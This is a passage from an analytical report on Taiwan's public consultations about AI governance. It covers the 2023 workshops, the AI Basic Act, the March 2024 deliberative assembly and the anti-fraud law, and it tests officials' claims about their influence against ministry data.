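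| The government should hold regular hearings and workshops (Taipei) | Articles 5 and 6: officials consult outside groups on testing tools, and a national committee includes civil society and industry | Ordinary members of the public have no guaranteed role |
| Workers need continuing training, and it matters who benefits from saved labour (both workshops) | Article 15: the government should narrow skills gaps and help people who lose jobs to AI find work | The Act does not settle how to share the gains |
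| The government should consider how to protect confidential information when using AI (poll) | Article 19: agencies must assess risks and set rules or internal controls | Agencies decide the details |

These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because labels, training and risk assessment were common proposals in many countries by 2024 and officials could have found them elsewhere. For at least one provision, on making data available for AI, the drafters named the foreign rules they had drawn on. The draft's explanatory note, quoted by the Control Yuan, refers to the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order.

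moda's own history of the law is more telling. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* dates the planning to 2024. It describes consultation with industry, government and academia, expert meetings, talks between ministries, and hearings in the legislature. The assemblies are missing, although the ministry that published this account had run them and had named the Act as a destination for their results. An official who read the workshop report may still have used it, and a full search of explanatory notes and committee records could yet turn up a citation. So far there is no known record of one.

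The Act also does little to make public deliberation a regular part of AI policy. Article 5 requires officials to consult interest groups, industry, academics, civil society groups and legal experts when they develop tools for evaluating AI. Article 6 creates a committee under the premier, which must meet at least once a year and includes academics and representatives of industry and civil society groups working on AI. Neither article provides a role for members of the public with no organisation behind them, and no article requires a public poll or a citizens' assembly.

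### vTaiwan's separate consultation

vTaiwan, the volunteer-run process behind the Uber discussions, had its own plans for the law, and people can easily mistake them for moda's assemblies. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, Cui said that vTaiwan wanted to approach government agencies and hold a public discussion once the draft was out. It would probably use Polis and a citizens' assembly, then put the results into Talk to the City. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, listed both the AI Basic Act and a guideline on generative AI as topics for 2024.

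vTaiwan had also worked on AI in 2023, including a citizens' assembly on 24 September and a project for OpenAI. Cui explained that the report for OpenAI drew mainly on an English-language international track rather than the Taiwanese one. None of this was part of moda's workshops in Taipei and Tainan, even though the groups shared tools and knew one another.

vTaiwan planned to ask people about a draft of the law, so it could have collected comments on particular articles. moda's workshops took place almost a year before the draft appeared, so participants could offer only general advice. If a legislator or official cited vTaiwan, that would show that a public consultation had informed the law, but not that the 2023 assemblies had.

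### What the Act leaves to be decided

Much of the law's effect depends on rules that agencies have yet to write. In *AI Watch*, a legal guide to AI regulation, Li and Hsiung describe the Act as a set of guiding principles that imposes no obligations on the private sector. Its general principle on labelling is therefore much weaker than the compulsory marks that participants in Tainan wanted. Article 5 calls for warnings on products that officials classify as high-risk, but officials first need a way to classify them.

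moda is responsible for that framework, and Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reported in January that the ministry was aiming to have it ready in the first quarter of the year. Other agencies must then write rules for their own fields. Article 18 gives the government two years from the Act's start to adopt, amend or repeal laws where necessary, so in December 2026 it still had a little over a year left.

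Civil society groups have continued to ask for more. After the Act passed, the Judicial Reform Foundation, which campaigns for changes to Taiwan's justice system, called for legal rights to know when AI is involved in a decision, to have the decision explained and to have a person review it. It also wanted the public to help make AI policy.

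## Criticism, lessons and the larger assembly of 2024

CIP's consultations for AI companies drew some of the same criticisms that the Taiwanese organisers had made of their own workshops. Democracy Technologies concluded that the pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet meet the usual standards for citizens' assemblies. The pilots took place only online, involved only Americans and had an unclear effect on the companies. For the Anthropic pilot, the organisers also screened out people with no prior knowledge of AI, to avoid off-topic statements.

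The points about the online format and the American participants don't apply to Taiwan, where people also met in person. Taiwan had no knowledge test, but recruiting through the Ideathon had a similar effect. The criticism about unclear effects applies more strongly to Taiwan. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues report in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025) that Anthropic went beyond its experimental model and used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. TAIDE's developers have published nothing comparable.

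Siddarth answered that CIP could have spent ten years designing a perfect process, but chose to run pilots that showed what was possible and then improve them. Siddarth hoped that public input would eventually become mandatory or part of a fixed standard. Huang wanted to give other organisations a method they could use themselves. Siddarth's answer is a reasonable defence of an experiment, but it is weaker for the Taiwan pilot because CIP had also promised that the results would enter government policy within a year.

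### Broad agreement and narrow questions

vTaiwan tested a related method in 2023 with the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute. Their project, Recursive Public, was one of ten that OpenAI funded to explore democratic input to AI. The idea was that the results of one discussion should feed into the next, because a single consultation on AI soon goes out of date. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, describe an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212.

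The international group discussed priorities for governing AI in general. At least 70% of voters agreed with 307 of its 389 statements (79%). The Taiwanese group discussed the harder question of what principles should guide AI on topics such as women's rights, where human rights may conflict with local law or culture. At least 70% of voters agreed with 43 of its 75 statements (57%), and only two statements reached 90% agreement.

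Devine and colleagues concluded that broad agreement on AI can break down when people face narrower decisions. The numbers fit that conclusion, but different people answered the two questions, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the question. Who takes part clearly matters too. The youth group discussed the same dilemma as the Taiwanese group, but only two of its 51 statements reached 70% agreement. The measure may also miss some agreement, because it appears to leave out statements that most people rejected. For example, 79% of the young people who took a side opposed having ChatGPT give different answers on women's rights in different countries.

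moda's 2023 exercise showed a similar pattern. Voters agreed almost unanimously on labelling sources, but the workshops split on the much narrower question of competition categories.

About 40 people from the Taiwanese group also met in person, and 36 more people then added their opinions online. However, no decision-maker was waiting for the project's results, whereas vTaiwan's earlier discussions could lead to action by Taiwan's parliament. Devine and colleagues recommended connecting future discussions to something participants cared about, such as a particular decision or law.

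They did not think every group had to resemble the population. vTaiwan tries to bring together the people with a stake in an issue, as it did in the Uber case. By that standard, the 2023 workshops needed more of the people AI was likely to affect, but didn't need to select participants at random.

### How much power the public had

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to describe the link between a public process and a decision. Their Democracy Levels framework ranks processes by how much power an authority gives up:

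- **Level 0:** The authority decides alone.
- **Level 1:** The public gives advice, on a question and at a time the authority chooses.
- **Level 2:** The public process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority uses a procedure set in advance to change or veto it.
- **Level 3:** The decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed scope.
- **Level 4:** The authority commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a certain condition arises.
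- **Level 5:** The authority gives up a whole area of decision-making, including decisions about when and how to consult the public.

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with CIP at Level 1. They do not rate Taiwan's, but it belongs there too, because moda chose the subject and the dates and promised only to inform policymakers.

moda could have gone further with the Ideathon. To reach Level 2, it could have asked participants to draft a rule on AI-made entries and promised to adopt it unless officials published reasons for changing it. It couldn't have made the same promise about the AI Basic Act, which needed the legislature's approval.

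More power would not necessarily have been better. The framework also assesses the quality of a process, including whether participants represent the relevant population, have enough information and produce something an authority can carry out. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a poor process more power can bind an authority to a bad decision. With the 2023 participants, that risk was small for the Ideathon's rules but much larger for national policy.

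### The March 2024 assembly

moda addressed several of these weaknesses in an online assembly on 23 March 2024. It was about information integrity, meaning whether people can trust what they see online and find out where it came from. moda's partners, listed in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, were National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, the Industrial Technology Research Institute and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

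They used Stanford's Deliberative Polling method, in which participants answer a survey, study balanced information, discuss the issues and then answer the survey again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how their opinions changed.

According to *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers. The messages came from 111, which is reserved for government texts so that people can recognise them. The organisers chose people from 1,760 valid replies to match the population by gender, age and region. They also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals through companies and social networks, so the sample was not entirely random.

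The participants watched two short videos and talked in online groups of about ten. Stanford's software managed the speaking order, limited speaking time and encouraged quieter people to join in. Each group chose questions for a panel of experts. The event took one afternoon.

| | 2023 workshops | 2024 assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Mostly Ideathon entrants, plus invited experts | Random text invitations, plus some digital professionals |
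| Participants | 95 | 447 |
| Format | One day in person in each of two cities | One afternoon online |
| Subject | Six topics, from education to copyright | How large platforms should use AI to protect information integrity |
| Next step | A report for policymakers and developers | A meeting with AI companies 25 days later |

Accounts of the assembly give slightly different numbers. According to the ministry's detailed report, 447 people attended both sessions, in 44 groups, 12 of them for digital practitioners. The ministry's news release rounds attendance to 450, a figure Tang also used four days after the event in a conversation with Stanford students published on archive.tw (2024). Tang later spoke of 45 rooms of ten, probably dividing the rounded total by ten. The survey results cover 436 people.

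This group was much closer to the population in age and gender than the 2023 participants were. About 51% were men, compared with 61% in the workshops, and 29% were 60 or older. But fewer than one in a hundred text messages had produced a valid reply, and about 88% of the people who took part had a college degree or higher. The organisers had wanted 53.6% of the sample to be people who used a computer or the internet at work, to match Taiwan's workforce, but 92.7% were. They weighted the results by gender, age and region, which would not correct for education or type of work.

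### What participants supported

After the discussion, 85.3% of participants agreed that large platforms should take primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% agreed with both. The organisers had asked participants to consider whether self-regulation or government supervision should be stronger, but participants could choose both in the survey.

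Most other proposals were also popular. Large fines for platforms that damaged information integrity by misusing AI had 85.5% support, and 89.7% wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content. Support for both had been a few points higher before the discussion.

The biggest change was in support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data, which fell from about 83% to 55.6%. An ordinary poll would have recorded overwhelming support for a policy that many people doubted after an afternoon of discussion. The ministry did not explain what changed their minds or report results for a comparison group that answered both surveys without taking part.

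Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) also reported that participants' average score on a knowledge quiz rose modestly, from 3.48 to 3.97. Participants became more likely to see both benefits and harms from AI. The share who trusted moda rose by about nine points to 68.2%. This is encouraging for the ministry but is weak evidence of the quality of the policies.

moda followed up quickly. On 17 April it met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as described in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*. The companies agreed that AI should be trustworthy, accurate and secure. They also described tools for identifying AI-made content, such as SynthID, which adds a hidden watermark to images. They already had these tools or planned to introduce them, so the tools were not concessions to the assembly. The most concrete result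 was that Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement to have their models tested by Taiwan's new AI evaluation centre.

This was a clearer route to decision-makers than the 2023 workshops had. The assembly still belongs at Level 1 because neither the companies nor the government had promised to adopt its recommendations.

### From the assembly to the fraud law

Tang has made a much bigger claim for the assembly. In Tang's account, people were angry about scam advertisements that used deepfakes of celebrities, so the government asked 200,000 people what to do. In one talk, Tang said participants had to persuade the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. Tang has also said that TAIDE combined proposals from all 44 rooms into a package that 85% supported and the other 15% could live with. The package became law, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

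The ministry's report describes a less direct process, in which the organisers prepared policy options in advance and the groups sent questions to the experts. The report does not mention TAIDE or a vote on a combined package. Tang's 85% may come from the survey results on platform responsibility or fines, but the survey had no category for people who could live with a proposal they didn't support.

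The Presidential Office of Taiwan's *總統府公報 第7734號* (2024) lists the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act among the laws published on 31 July 2024. The Act took effect the same day, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content*. Tang has said that regulation came only two months after the assembly. That fits the draft, which Tang elsewhere dates to May, but the Act came more than four months after the assembly.

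One part of the policy, platform liability for scam advertisements, predated the assembly. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript of a talk from late 2023, Tang described a recent amendment under which a platform that failed to remove a scam advertisement after a warning could be liable for the victim's losses. Tang said that Facebook had cooperated and Taiwan had not needed to fine it. Taipei Times (2023) reported that Meta and Google had already taken down 1,363 scam investment advertisements at a regulator's request in about six weeks in spring 2023.

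The 2024 law added duties that apply before anyone complains. Under detailed rules in force since 30 November 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs requires the advertising platforms it has designated to verify who places and pays for each advertisement. They must also have a plan to prevent fraud, publish regular transparency reports, and remove fraudulent advertisements by a deadline after an official notice. The law also imposes duties on payment services, online shops and online game companies, which were outside the assembly's subject.

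Identity checks on advertisers are central to Tang's account, but the published survey has no question about them. Some participants supported a different policy, giving every internet user a unique anonymous digital ID. Participants may have discussed checking advertisers' identities in their groups without the idea reaching the published summary. The checks also had a precedent in a 2019 agreement, described by Tang, under which Facebook would verify political advertisers. Taiwan then planned to extend this to all advertising.

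The assembly and the draft law match most clearly on labelling, as participants wanted labels on AI-generated content and the draft required advertisements to disclose deepfakes of real people. In its report on the assembly, the ministry presented the draft as in line with public expectations. The assembly may well have given officials more confidence in that rule and in strong penalties, but there is no good evidence that it produced the main parts of the law.

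### The 94% figure

Tang attributes the 94% figure to official sources. The closest match is a series of counts that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) has kept since December 2023, when it began scanning online ads for likely scams. The table compares the worst week of 2024 with later weekly averages, using figures from the ministry's March 2025 report and *United Against Fraud* (2026).

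| Type of advertisement | Worst week of 2024 | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 38,139 | 902 (down 98%) | 670 (down 98%) |
| Investment and finance | 77,484 | 5,282 (down 93%) | 388 (down 99%) |

Neither row gives exactly 94%, but both show a fall of more than 94% by mid-2026. Impersonation had already fallen by more than that by January 2025. Tang has applied the figure to impersonation advertisements in some talks and to deepfake investment scams in others, so it could come from either count.

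Measuring from the worst week makes the fall look only slightly larger. Taipei Times (2025) reported the ministry's figure for May 2024 as more than 30,000 impersonation advertisements a week. By June 2025 there were fewer than 1,000, still a drop of about 97%.

The timing makes it harder to credit the law alone for the fall in impersonation. By January 2025, when the fall was almost complete, the detailed rules had been in force for only two months, and other measures had started earlier. In late May 2024, moda opened a mailbox where public figures could report fake advertisements. By 30 August it had set up reporting channels with 44 of them, and some said the problem was starting to come under control, according to moda's *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施* (2024). Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to moda's *Ministry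 of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026).

The law could have helped before its detailed rules took effect, because platforms knew the rules were coming and had a reason to act early. Weekly counts for the second half of 2024 would show whether the numbers fell before the law passed, after it passed or after the rules began. Even then, the law's effect would be hard to separate from that of other measures. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, credits Taiwan's wider anti-fraud initiative, which involved several agencies, AI detection tools and a public reporting platform.

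The counts also cover only the advertisements moda's scans detect. A deputy head of the ministry's digital industries agency warned in June 2025 that scammers' tactics were still changing. The next month, police said investment scams were still prevalent on social media, and Taipei Times (2025) reported that Meta had removed 26,074 scam advertisements in the second quarter, or about 2,000 a week. Taiwan News reported that in one week that spring the ministry confirmed 3,401 cases of online fraud, nearly 93% of them from Meta's platforms. These totals include more than celebrity deepfakes, so they don't contradict the fall in impersonation, but they don't support Tang's description of deepfake investment scams as "all but solved".

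### Assemblies after 2024

In 2026, Tang said that moda now held alignment assemblies for every category of AI risk and included the people each kind of system harms. If so, the assemblies have gone from a series of experiments to a regular part of Taiwan's AI policy. Taiwan might even be approaching Level 4 if each new risk automatically led to an assembly and the results were binding, though Tang did not say that the results were binding.

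moda had said after the 2024 assembly that it would hold similar events, so some may have taken place. But the ministry's stated priorities for 2026 offer no direct support for Tang's claim. The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists them as developing the AI industry, strengthening cybersecurity, fighting fraud and improving digital government. Officials could use assemblies for any of these without making them a priority in their own right.

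Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) collected public and business views in 2025 and reports more than 8,000 valid survey responses on subjects including people's AI readiness and online safety habits. A survey of that size can show what people think, but it doesn't give them a chance to question experts or change their minds after hearing from others. To confirm Tang's claim, moda would need to publish the dates and subjects of the assemblies, how it chose the participants, and what officials did with their recommendations.
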